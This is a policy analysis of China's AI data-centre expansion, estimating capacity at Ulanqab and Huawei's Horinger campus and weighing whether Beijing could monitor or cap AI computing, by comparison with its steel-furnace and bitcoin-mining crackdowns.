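The best-known figure for Ulanqab's data-centre capacity is 12.5 gigawatts, most of which is only planned. The figure comes from an August 2026 Goldman Sachs study, which 腾讯财经's *草原上的“Token工厂”* summarises. Goldman added the capacity companies were already running to the capacity they had committed to build.

| What Goldman counted | Date | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
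| Online | 2025 | about 1.2 GW |
| In use | 2025 | about 0.8 GW |
| Operating and planned | July 2025 | 3.3 GW |
| Operating and planned | June 2026 | 12.5 GW |

Nearly three-quarters of the 12.5 GW was therefore less than a year old. Local authorities told Zhang (2026, *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*) that the high-tech zone had 720,000 racks by October, with 460,000 in operation. If these are standard 2.5-kilowatt racks, companies had built about 1.8 GW and were running 1.15 GW of it. That would leave at least 85% of the 12.5 GW unbuilt.

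Figures for planned capacity also vary. Envision, a wind-turbine company that has moved into data centres, describes its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab as a 2 GW project, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 800 MW of computing equipment, of which Envision had delivered 120 MW. Many other projects were still at the paperwork stage and would open no earlier than the end of 2027, according to 虎嗅's *我的五线老家成了“Token之都”* (2026). Zheng Zihao, who runs Envision's data-centre business, expects large-scale delivery only after 2028.

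The capacity built so far does seem to be busy. Goldman estimates that Ulanqab's data centres used 3.3 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives the local statistics bureau's figure of 4 billion. These totals equal an average draw of 0.76–0.92 GW, including cooling. Idle chips use much less power than busy ones, so this is better evidence of real work than a company's claim. But it measures power, so it can't be compared directly with CAICT's 36.8% of card-hours.

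Ulanqab has empty halls too. 刘 and 李 walked around a 13-hectare campus there that had five large halls but no GPUs or guards (*乌兰察布72小时，目睹AI时代的工业奇观*, 2026). They found thousands of labourers building more halls five kilometres away.

### Why the firms came

Huawei signed its first agreement with Ulanqab in 2013 and opened a data centre there in 2016. Apple followed in 2018 and Alibaba Cloud in 2020. Alibaba ran out of capacity in the city in late 2023 and now operates nearly half of the data centres there, according to Caixin Global. ByteDance, the video company Kuaishou and DeepSeek have also come. 虎嗅 reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips, mainly for inference.

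Wang Zhaoyang, who manages Alibaba Cloud's local AI data centre, told Chen in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* that cheap electricity was the decisive attraction. It costs 0.32–0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Wang put the saving at 5 billion yuan a year, a figure Caixin Global gives for a 1 GW centre. That looks too high, because such a centre would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year and would save 2.2–3.3 billion yuan compared with Zhejiang's price of 0.6–0.7 yuan. Wang also said that power supply had become the industry's bottleneck. Getting a gigawatt soon may therefore matter more to Alibaba than the discount.

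Ulanqab is about 240 kilometres from Beijing in a straight line, and data makes the round trip in 4.2 milliseconds. That is fast enough for almost any AI service, which helps explain why DeepSeek would run finished models there as well as train new ones. The city's average temperature is 4.3 degrees, so operators can cool their servers with outside air for about ten months of the year.

Local officials also spent years preparing for data centres. In 2013 the city set up a joint team with Huawei to sort out power, land and network connections (凤凰AI研究院, 2026, *内蒙这座被低估的草原小城，挤满了互联网大厂*). Western Inner Mongolia has its own electricity grid, separate from those of the two central companies that serve most of the country. Data centres there can connect directly to wind farms (沈, 2026, *Token与土豆齐飞，乌兰察布藏不住了*). Beijing may therefore have less control over power connections in Ulanqab than in most Chinese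 cities.

Tan and colleagues found that Envision is building all four phases of the Galaxy campus to order for two internet companies. In a typical county project, by contrast, the county might buy a thousand chips before looking for tenants, and it risks not finding any.

Ulanqab's government has earned little from its data centres. 沈 estimates that only 10–15% of a project's investment stays in the area, mostly for land, construction and electricity, and that much of the tax goes to wherever the parent company is registered. Computing brought the city 368 million yuan in tax in 2025, less than half of what its ferroalloy smelters paid, according to 凤凰网科技's *高盛称乌兰察布为亚太最大AI算力集群，22个数据中心同时在建* (2026). A county that copied Ulanqab to repair its budget would probably raise less than it hoped, even if its data centres found customers.

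### Huawei's site in Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how much computing power Huawei has in Horinger. They started with satellite images. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its servers can use.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the north zone because it had too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. The other two zones together had four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of equipment. Cottier and Bye saw signs of operation at three of these buildings, such as coloured smears in the images where fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts those three at 170 megawatts.

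Cottier and Bye estimated which chips the site held from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into use four months after they were sold. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the site would have the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

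The range is wide because neither cooling equipment nor a turning fan shows how many racks are full. The equipment indicates how much a building could hold, and a turning fan indicates that something inside is on. Epoch AI therefore uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the whole Horinger New Area, though Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and only about 12% even at the top of the range. It has 18% as much electrical power as Colossus 2, which has about 946 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The rest of the difference in computing power comes from the chips, because Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing out of each megawatt.

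The site is very large by Chinese standards. It holds about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, and its 81 EFLOPS is about 4% of the national total MIIT reported for June.

### Did the hub plan bring them?

Both places are inside the Inner Mongolia hub. Horinger is the hub's named cluster, and 凤凰AI研究院 describes Ulanqab as one of the hub's starting zones in 2022, so the data centres were built where the plan intended. Experts quoted by the state-run Global Times saw the rush to Ulanqab as proof of China's "institutional advantages".

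Hub status does not explain well why large firms went to Ulanqab. Huawei, Apple and Alibaba had all chosen it before the NDRC approved the hubs. Alibaba's largest base used to be in Zhangjiakou, which is also a hub cluster, so hub status can't explain why the company's growth moved to Ulanqab. Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei had the same status, but their racks were mostly empty in 2025.

Horinger is a better case for the plan, because Huawei started clearing land there in October 2023, after Beijing had named the cluster. But Huawei already had a data centre in Ulanqab and knew what the region offered. Beijing may have chosen Inner Mongolia for the same reasons as the companies.

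The plan may have mattered more from 2025 on, by closing off other places. Goldman Sachs' *The Outlook for Data Centers in Asia* (2026) describes informal guidance from regulators that limits approvals for new data centres and steers them towards the hubs. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports a finding by the research firm BloombergNEF that large projects need national approval before construction can begin. A company that might have built near Shanghai could therefore have gone to Ulanqab because it expected to be refused elsewhere. Showing this would require a list of refused projects. The public evidence suggests that the companies mostly wanted to be in Ulanqab anyway. The guidance didn't hold Ulanqab back, since its commitments nearly quadrupled in a year.

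### A shortage next to a glut

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost none of the cards in the company's cloud servers were idle, according to 赛格大道. Wu had an interest in saying so, but Alibaba's rivals were short of chips too. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

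The idle chips couldn't fill this gap, partly because they were scattered. About 2.4 billion card-hours went unused in 2025, equivalent to 274,000 chips sitting idle all year. DeepSeek wants more than half that many chips in one city. Spread evenly over China's 500 centres, the idle chips would come to about 550 per centre, of different makes and often poorly connected. A company that needs 100,000 identical chips for a single system can't put it together from chips spread across 180 counties.

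The same shortage will limit Ulanqab. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for Chinese chips is at least 4.2 million. If Ulanqab uses as much power per unit of computing as Horinger, the 11.3 GW it has yet to build would need the equivalent of about 5.4 million H100s. Even if every SMIC chip were as good as a 910C, that would take nearly three years of SMIC's entire output at the 2026 rate. Imports and better chips could shorten that time, but much of the 12.5 GW will probably be built late or never.

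Meanwhile, companies rent computing power abroad. An engineer in China can write the code and send the job to a data centre in Malaysia. The chips never enter China, and American export controls do not currently forbid this remote use, though 赛格大道 says the loophole is narrowing. Investment in computing in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has reached 49 billion dollars. About a third has Chinese backing, and ByteDance alone has invested more than 2.1 billion dollars.

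Nobody has a reliable figure for how much compute Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers don't publish this figure, if they track it at all. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to China at the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, including an estimate for Western clouds. A second estimate, based on the work that Chinese firms do, came to 2.8 million, but its author admits to a lot of guesswork.

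### Who owns the compute stock?

Beijing doesn't seem to publish a breakdown of AI computing by owner. 盛 and colleagues estimate that governments and their platforms make up about 35% of investors, but a county with a thousand chips may count as much as Alibaba in that figure.

If local governments and their platforms own 35% of the 500 centres in use, they have about 175. At 1,000 PFLOPS each, the capacity of Jinan's 2023 centre, these would provide roughly 175 EFLOPS, or 8% of MIIT's June total. At 2,000 PFLOPS each, the capacity of Longgang's first phase, the share would be 16%. The state procurement that Reuters counted from 2023 to mid-2025 would buy about 160 EFLOPS, which supports the lower estimate.

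Most of the rest is probably in large clusters. MIIT counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, a figure 观察者网 cites, and 52 by the following June. The 42 clusters had at least 420,000 chips in total, and probably far more. The table shows three large clusters. Data for the second comes from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), and data for the third comes from Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, a copy of Epoch's data.

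| Site | Owner of the chips | Chips | Approximate capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei | 113,000 | 81 EFLOPS |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | about 160,000 | 123 EFLOPS |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei (Zhangjiakou) | Alibaba | 213,000 | 32 EFLOPS |

Alibaba's site has the most chips but the least computing power, because it uses Nvidia's weak H20. Together the three sites have about 490,000 chips, more than the minimum for all 42 clusters, and about 11% of the country's AI computing power. On these estimates, three technology companies may have as much computing power at three sites as local governments have at well over a hundred.

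The telecoms companies' share is the hardest to estimate. China Mobile's centre in Harbin and China Unicom's site in Qinghai together have about 24 EFLOPS, or 1% of the total, but the three telecoms companies certainly own much more. If they hold 5–20%, and universities, smaller firms and speculators another 10%, technology companies would own between half and three-quarters, though this is a guess.

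The technology companies' share is probably rising. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance planned to invest 680 billion yuan in 2026. If they spent it all on Chinese data centres at Epoch's estimated cost for Horinger, roughly 530,000 yuan per PFLOPS, it would buy about 1,280 EFLOPS, more than half of China's total computing capacity in June.

A data centre's owner is also not always its user. Ma suggests that large Chinese technology companies may rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own, which would help explain why the top American firms outspend them by about eight to one. Ma does not measure this reliance. If the suggestion is right, some state-owned clusters are full of work for ByteDance or Tencent, and idle clusters make up an even smaller share of the total.

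### What Beijing can see inside the large clusters

Few county centres come close to CAICT's threshold of about 10,000 high-end chips for training a large general model. If a handful of companies own most of the clusters that large, then waste in the counties is weak evidence of how well Beijing controls the most advanced AI work. To control that work, Beijing would have to monitor about 50 sites and a much smaller number of owners.

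Sites of this size are hard to hide. Epoch's researchers tracked Huawei's campus from another continent and learned from a local government notice that a fourth building was finished. Central officials can also consult energy reviews, licences and, in most of the country, the grid companies' meter readings. MIIT can count the clusters of 10,000 chips, so someone is reporting at least that these clusters exist.

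It is much less clear that the companies report what they run. Epoch can only guess that ByteDance owns the chips in VNET's buildings. Beijing could ask, but no public rule seems to require Alibaba or ByteDance to tell a central agency which models they are training or on how many chips. They may do so privately.

Ulanqab's own figures give some reason for doubt. The city reported 172 EFLOPS at the end of June. If VNET's site has the 123 EFLOPS that Epoch estimates, it accounts for more than 70% of the city's computing power with less than a fifth of the power capacity online in 2025. That would leave 49 EFLOPS for Huawei, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Alibaba alone runs nearly half of the city's data centres. Epoch's estimate may be far too high, which is plausible given its wide range for Horinger. Alternatively, most of the other buildings may hold ordinary servers and weak chips, or the city's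 total may leave out chips that companies keep for their own use.

The unmonitored part of the national total is a bigger problem for the argument. In the summer of 2026, the NDA's platform did not cover about a million PFLOPS, equal to 12 sites like Huawei's in Horinger. Nobody outside the government knows whether this capacity is mostly in county centres or in the large firms' private clusters. If it is mostly in private clusters, Beijing knows least about the sites with the most capable chips. Local governments, such as Jinan's, are also planning much larger clusters than before, so the distinction between a wasteful city project and a frontier training site may not last.

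Beijing's chip policy has made some computing capacity harder to monitor. Beijing wanted ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, where Chinese inspectors can't visit and Chinese agencies don't read the electricity meters. It therefore has to rely on the companies to report how they use those chips.

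## Competing readings of how much Beijing controls

Writers who agree that many Chinese AI data centres are idle still differ on what this shows about Beijing's power. Some blame ignorance in Beijing, while others point to deliberate tolerance, local officials following orders too literally, or a shortage of good chips. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different outcomes if Beijing wanted less AI computing in China instead of more.

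### Misinformed planners and unruly provinces

The least flattering reading is that the planners misunderstood data centres and local governments did as they liked. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* argues the first part. The NDRC justified the hub plan by saying that electricity can account for 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude the building and the chips. With those included, ChinaTalk estimates that electricity makes up only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt site. Skilled staff were also scarce in the west, since 87.5% of China's data-centre talent was in the north, east and south in 2021. ChinaTalk concludes that poor provinces went into debt because the theory behind the plan was wrong.

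The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that officials in western China saw the hub plan as a chance to attract investment and improve their political standing. Angela Zhang, in OrissaPost's *Democracy vs. data centers*, finds the logic of central planning attractive but notes that local governments kept offering generous subsidies for new projects. Even in 2025, the year of Beijing's curbs, builders publicly tendered more than 222 projects worth over 100 million yuan each, according to 观察者网.

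The planners seem to have been wrong about electricity, since a centre the size of Longgang's would save only about 2.5% of its building cost each year by moving from Zhejiang to Xinjiang. ChinaTalk's evidence on location is weaker. Most of the ten provinces it lists as having the most chips are in the east, led by Hebei and Guangdong. But eight of the ten, all except Shanxi and Shandong, are in hub regions, because the plan always included the areas around the big eastern cities. The list is therefore stronger evidence against the slogan about moving west than against the plan itself.

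Beijing's lack of a reliable chip count doesn't explain the whole boom, because an expert at the NDRC's own information centre had publicly warned of a glut by April 2024. Local governments also weren't acting entirely against Beijing's wishes, since Beijing later gave them bond money for computing.

### Waste as the price of experiment

Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, has a more favourable explanation. In *A conversation with Yuen Yuen Ang* (2023), she defines "directed improvisation" as direction from the central government combined with improvisation by many local governments. Beijing sets a broad goal, and local officials look for ways to reach it that suit their area.

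Ang (2026), in *Industrial Policy Under Uncertainty*, describes how the centre steers this process. It first gives ambiguous signals that neither endorse nor forbid a new activity. When something works, it gives explicit approval and draws red lines around the risks it won't accept. Her example is online shopping. The first central directive, in 2000, covered little more than putting information online and designing web pages. Fifteen years later, after the industry had proved itself, the State Council approved a request from Zhejiang province to set up experimental zones for cross-border online trade.

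Some analysts see waste as part of Beijing's method. Ang writes in her 2024 essay, *Yuen Yuen Ang explains China's seemingly contradictory trajectory*, that central leaders accept inefficiency as long as some champions emerge. China had more than 450 car factories, a third of them running at less than 20% of capacity, and she expected most producers to go bust, leaving a few giants like BYD. TechSpot reports that Jimmy Goodrich, the RAND adviser who blamed inexperienced builders for the glut, also thinks Beijing will see idle data centres as a "necessary evil". Zhang goes further in *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage*, published in The Independent (Uganda), and calls overcapacity a source of strength because AI needs cheap hardware in many places.

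Xinjiang fits Ang's theory best. It built data centres outside the 2022 map, and Beijing later gave it the same privileges as the hubs. The 2025 curbs look like her ambiguous signals because they include the phrase "in principle" and don't define "small" projects, while the order against foreign chips looks like a red line.

But most local AI centres were much alike, whereas improvisation should produce variety. Guizhou did improvise with what it had. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that provinces like Guizhou found their roles through their natural resources and existing industries, without instructions from Beijing. The same article also says that the hub plan forces western provinces to specialise, but Guizhou had been building large data centres for years before the plan, so the first claim is more convincing. Elsewhere, counties hundreds of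 kilometres apart bought a thousand or so chips each and waited for tenants, so Beijing learned little from each additional centre.

The comparison with cars also has limits. A struggling carmaker still sells cars, which forces BYD to keep its prices down, and trains engineers whom BYD can hire. An idle computing centre may make computing power cheaper to rent for a while, but it does much less for eventual winners like ByteDance and DeepSeek, which need far larger clusters.

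Ang herself doubts that the system still works as it did. In an interview with Chang for a Beijing business school, she said China had gone back towards a more controlling, top-down approach. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), similarly finds that policy has become more centralised under Xi and that this may suppress local experiments. The boom in computing centres may therefore have been closer to a political campaign than to local experimentation. Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that when a technology becomes a national political campaign, the scale of mobilisation can lead to reckless investment. He expects the correction to come from the top too, through a political signal that outsiders can't easily predict.

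Ang's theory has a weakness, because almost any mixture of building and restraint fits it. If local governments had ignored a clear order from Beijing to stop building, backed by penalties, that would be strong evidence that Beijing wasn't merely tolerating waste. But Beijing never issued such an order for computing.

### Obedience to the wrong measure

赛格大道 argues that the racks are empty because officials carried out Beijing's wishes too thoroughly, whereas the usual complaint is that they disobeyed. In its account, officials measured progress towards Beijing's goal of computing without foreign help by the number of buildings, which left chips idle.

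The same thing happened with patents. Ang and her co-authors found that after Beijing set ambitious patent targets, local officials encouraged junk patents to raise the numbers, and the share of really new inventions fell.

Chongqing's computing plan supports this explanation, because none of its numerical targets measures how much of the computing power is in use. But local governments didn't come up with the idea of setting targets for what gets built. MIIT's 2023 plan called for 50 AI computing centres and gave a national total in EFLOPS, so Beijing bears much of the blame if this was the wrong measure.

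However, local officials seem to have followed Beijing's instructions selectively, paying most attention to those that came with money or a visible project to open. Beijing told cities with half-empty data centres not to plan large new ones, and it warned repeatedly against blind building. An official who followed every instruction would have heeded these too. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai also approved centres designed for 115,000 Nvidia chips, despite Beijing's push for independence from foreign technology.

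### Too few good chips and too many poor ones

观察者网 rejects the idea of a surplus, arguing that China is short of good computing power and can't find users for the poor kind. 盛 and colleagues also describe a surplus of inefficient computing alongside a shortage of effective computing, though they worry much more about local debt. 观察者网 compares the situation to solar panels, electric cars and batteries, where China overbuilt and then weeded out weak producers. It expects some centres to become national hubs, some to run models for local industries and some to join larger networks, while others may stay nearly empty until their owners write them off.

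This is the best explanation of why Alibaba could be short of chips while a park in the west was less than half used. It also means we can learn little about Beijing's authority from a national average utilisation rate. If technology companies own more than half of the computing power, as seems likely, a county's empty data centre and ByteDance's full one need separate explanations.

But the mismatch has a lot to do with control. As 观察者网 itself points out, a computing centre without customers can still go on a state company's balance sheet, attract bank credit and help promote a city. Beijing sets many of the rules that make this possible, and its orders on chips probably also made the mismatch worse.

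The mismatch explains why chips are idle, and selective obedience explains why local governments bought them. Tolerance is a plausible reason for Beijing's mild response. These explanations don't show whether Beijing could have stopped the building, because it never made a determined attempt to do so, though it has made such attempts in two other industries.

### Steel furnaces missing from the statistics

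Induction furnaces melt scrap into cheap, low-grade steel. Beijing had tried and failed to get rid of them before, according to S&P Global (2017), but in 2017 it set a deadline of 30 June.

The campaign began on 13 January, when MIIT banned the sale of scrap to the furnaces' operators. Six days later Beijing ordered the provinces to track down unlawful steelmakers and send their names to central agencies. In February Jiangsu province made one company seal ten furnaces, with a capacity of 2 million tonnes a year, and promise never to use them again. By late April China had closed more than 500 mills with a capacity of 119 million tonnes, a steel association official said in SMM's *CISA* (2017), and nine inspection teams were about to set out.

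*Recent developments in steelmaking capacity* (Mabashi, 2018), a study for the OECD, says MIIT reported that the year's closures came to 140 million tonnes of capacity. Official statistics had included none of these furnaces, whose capacity equalled about 13% of the steelmaking capacity the OECD counted in China for 2016.

MIIT was reporting on its own success, but trade figures support its account. Yicai Global's *China's Scrap Steel Exports Skyrocketed Last Year After Ditiaogang Ban* (2018) reports that scrap exports jumped from around 1,000 tonnes to more than 2.2 million in 2017, despite a 40% tariff. Dealers had evidently lost customers at home. Recorded scrap use inside China also rose, which the recycling industry's international association linked to the closures. Recycling Today reports that the furnaces had used about 60 million tonnes of scrap in 2016 that official figures left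 out. After the closures, some of that supply presumably went to mills that officials did count.

The campaign may also have been easier than it sounds. If a tonne of scrap makes roughly a tonne of steel, those 60 million tonnes of scrap mean the furnaces were running at less than half their capacity, so much of what Beijing closed was already idle.

Ordinary closure orders had a more doubtful record. China removed over 80 million tonnes of steel capacity in 2016, but S&P Global notes that about 30 million of that was already idle. *China steel capacity increases despite factory closures* (2017), published by Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, reported that operating capacity rose by 36.5 million tonnes. Bai, writing for the consultancy CRU, disputes this and thinks capacity fell, but agrees that the early cuts covered easy targets such as idle mills.

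Beijing didn't have a good register of furnaces when it started. It required lists from the provinces, cut off the scrap supply and sent inspectors. A gap in the official statistics is therefore weaker evidence that Beijing lacks control than it seems, because Beijing may just not have tried hard to fill it yet.

### Bitcoin miners who came back

Bitcoin mines are halls of specialised computers that earn cryptocurrency by solving puzzles. Some local governments welcomed them as buyers of spare electricity, and China had more mining than any other country until Beijing banned it in 2021.

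Cambridge University's figures show China's share of the world's bitcoin mining falling to zero in July 2021. Cambridge Judge Business School reported that the share was back at about 21% in the data to January 2022, second only to the United States. The zero was probably wrong. According to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, miners seem to have hidden behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safe. Alexander Neumueller, who led the Cambridge project, said it was unclear how many had unplugged their machines (The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*).

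Sales of mining machines are a useful check, because a miner who hides a location still has to buy equipment. Canaan, a large Chinese manufacturer, made only 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022, according to a Reuters report republished by GulfBase (2025). The ban had evidently reduced sales there, but China's share of Canaan's revenue rose to 30.3% in 2024, and a source told Reuters that it passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Although the ban was still in force, China's share of world mining was back to 14% by the end of October 2025, and another estimate put it at 15–20%. The worldwide network had grown so much that even 14% probably meant more computing than 21% had in early 2022.

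Overbuilt data centres helped bitcoin miners return. A source at a mining machine maker told Reuters that cash-strapped local governments had invested too much in data centres, leaving a glut of electricity and computing power. AI chips are bad at mining bitcoin, so the miners probably used the spare power connections and buildings. If so, local overbuilding weakened Beijing's ban on bitcoin mining.

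Supply may partly explain the difference from steel. Beijing cut off the furnaces' supply of scrap, but Canaan says that making and selling mining machines is still legal in China. Officials therefore had to find the machines after people had bought them.

### Are AI chips easier to find?

AI centres resemble the furnaces in some ways and the mines in others.

| | Induction furnaces | Bitcoin mines | AI computing centres |
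| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can owners split the work between small sites? | Yes, though each needs deliveries of scrap | Yes, very easily | Easily for running finished models, but not for training large ones |
| Legal status | Banned | Banned | Legal and encouraged |
| Supply that Beijing could cut | Scrap | Mining machines, though sales stayed legal | Advanced chips |
| Clues for outsiders | Scrap trade | Machine sales, and the network's public total | Large cooling systems and power connections |

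A cluster that can train a large model is much easier to find than a cryptocurrency mine. It needs thousands of chips close together, a big power supply and a lot of cooling, which is how Epoch AI could estimate the size of Huawei's site from satellite images. Covert miners relied on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites, according to Cambridge research quoted in Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*.

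A county data centre with a thousand chips could be hidden somewhat like a cryptocurrency mine, because it draws only a couple of megawatts and looks like any other data centre from outside. At the moment its owner wants it to be found, because it needs customers. The owner would have a reason to hide it if Beijing limited AI computing and the owner stood to lose the chips.

AI data centres are also harder to inspect because they are legal. In July 2017, an inspector only had to find a working induction furnace to establish an offence, but one who finds a hall of AI chips would have to work out whether they were within the limit.

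### What a limit on AI computing would require

Suppose Beijing promised to limit AI computing inside China. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms: large clusters are detectable, governments can deny people access to chips, computing power is measurable, and only a few companies make the best chips. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing out of any controls.

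China's experience suggests that a country's total computing power is hard to measure. The official total doubled in six months, perhaps partly because officials counted older machines they had missed before. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, which is true of a single chip under test. A limit on computing power would need to set one numerical precision and one rule for counting chips in storage. Otherwise, a city could meet the limit by changing the units it reports in.

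Beijing could probably stop new large sites. Builders need land, electricity and usually an energy review, and fewer than 60 sites in the country had more than 10,000 chips in June 2026. At least 85% of Ulanqab's planned 12.5 gigawatts was still unbuilt that autumn, so a firm order to a few companies could prevent a lot of computing capacity from being built. But Beijing's rules on location are poor evidence that such an order would work, because they allowed exceptions and Jinan went ahead with a 100,000-chip project outside the clusters. The steel campaign is better evidence because it had a deadline and inspectors. Beijing would also have to act quickly, because Chinese builders can finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year.

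A ban on new buildings wouldn't be enough by itself, because companies could still fill the empty racks in existing halls.

The cases most strongly support the view that Beijing can restrict the supply of chips, because it kept about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong even though Chinese companies wanted them.

However, Beijing has only shown that it can hold back foreign chips, which it did to help Chinese chipmakers. A real limit would mean restraining those chipmakers. In practice, this might be easier than policing the border, because production is so concentrated that inspectors could watch a few factories. 赛格大道 estimates that Huawei takes about 43% of China's limited advanced chipmaking capacity and Cambricon, another chip designer, about 11%. Politically, it would be much harder, since Beijing has spent years trying to raise Chinese chipmakers' output, and none of the seven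 cases shows it asking one to produce less.

Beijing is less able to find chips that are already in the country. In the summer of 2026 the NDA's monitoring platform missed about a million PFLOPS of computing capacity, and owners of smuggled Nvidia chips already had good reason not to report them. The steel campaign suggests that Beijing could improve its count within months by ordering every province to produce a list, but owners can move chips secretly by lorry, which makes them harder to track than furnaces.

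Even an excellent count might not be accurate enough for a limit on training. If officials missed only 1% of the AI computing that MIIT reported for June 2026, they would miss about 22 EFLOPS. That equals about 22,000 H100s, or two clusters big enough to train a large general model by CAICT's rule of thumb. Looking for big concentrations of chips would therefore make more sense than trying to count every chip. This fits Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small centres alone, as long as someone checks that their chips stay where they are.

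The idle centres would matter more under a limit than they do now. If companies couldn't buy new chips, they would look for unused ones, and a county with a failed computing centre would own something valuable. Many of the idle chips are unsuitable for a large training job, but a buyer could gather the better ones in one hall, so Beijing would have to track those sales.

The cases offer the least support for the claim that Beijing controls what the chips run. Xiamen's specification calls for computing centres to report each customer's name and the hourly load on its chips. That data would show whether a cluster was busy, but not whether it was training a new model or answering users' questions. There is also no public sign that anyone checks whether large companies use their H200s only for training, as officials reportedly told them to.

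Bitcoin mining shows how hard it can be to enforce rules about how hardware is used. People mined illegally for years, even though a bitcoin machine has essentially one purpose and an inspector who finds it running knows what it's doing. Such rules would probably be harder to enforce for AI chips, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or edit photos.

Beijing has some influence inside the companies. American Affairs points out that China regulates algorithms more actively than the United States does. DiPippo and colleagues describe how the state steers private firms through regulation, Party organisations within them and small shareholdings. A handful of companies own most of the large clusters, so officials could require each one to report its big training runs and let inspectors read the logs. This might work well while the companies cooperated, but they would write the logs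 themselves, so a company that wanted to cheat could falsify them.

Beijing would also have to enforce any of these controls for years, which it failed to do with the bitcoin miners. Other steel mills opposed the furnaces because their cheap output was undermining the market. A limit on AI computing would hurt chipmakers, technology companies and indebted local governments, and few of them would have much reason to report others who broke it.
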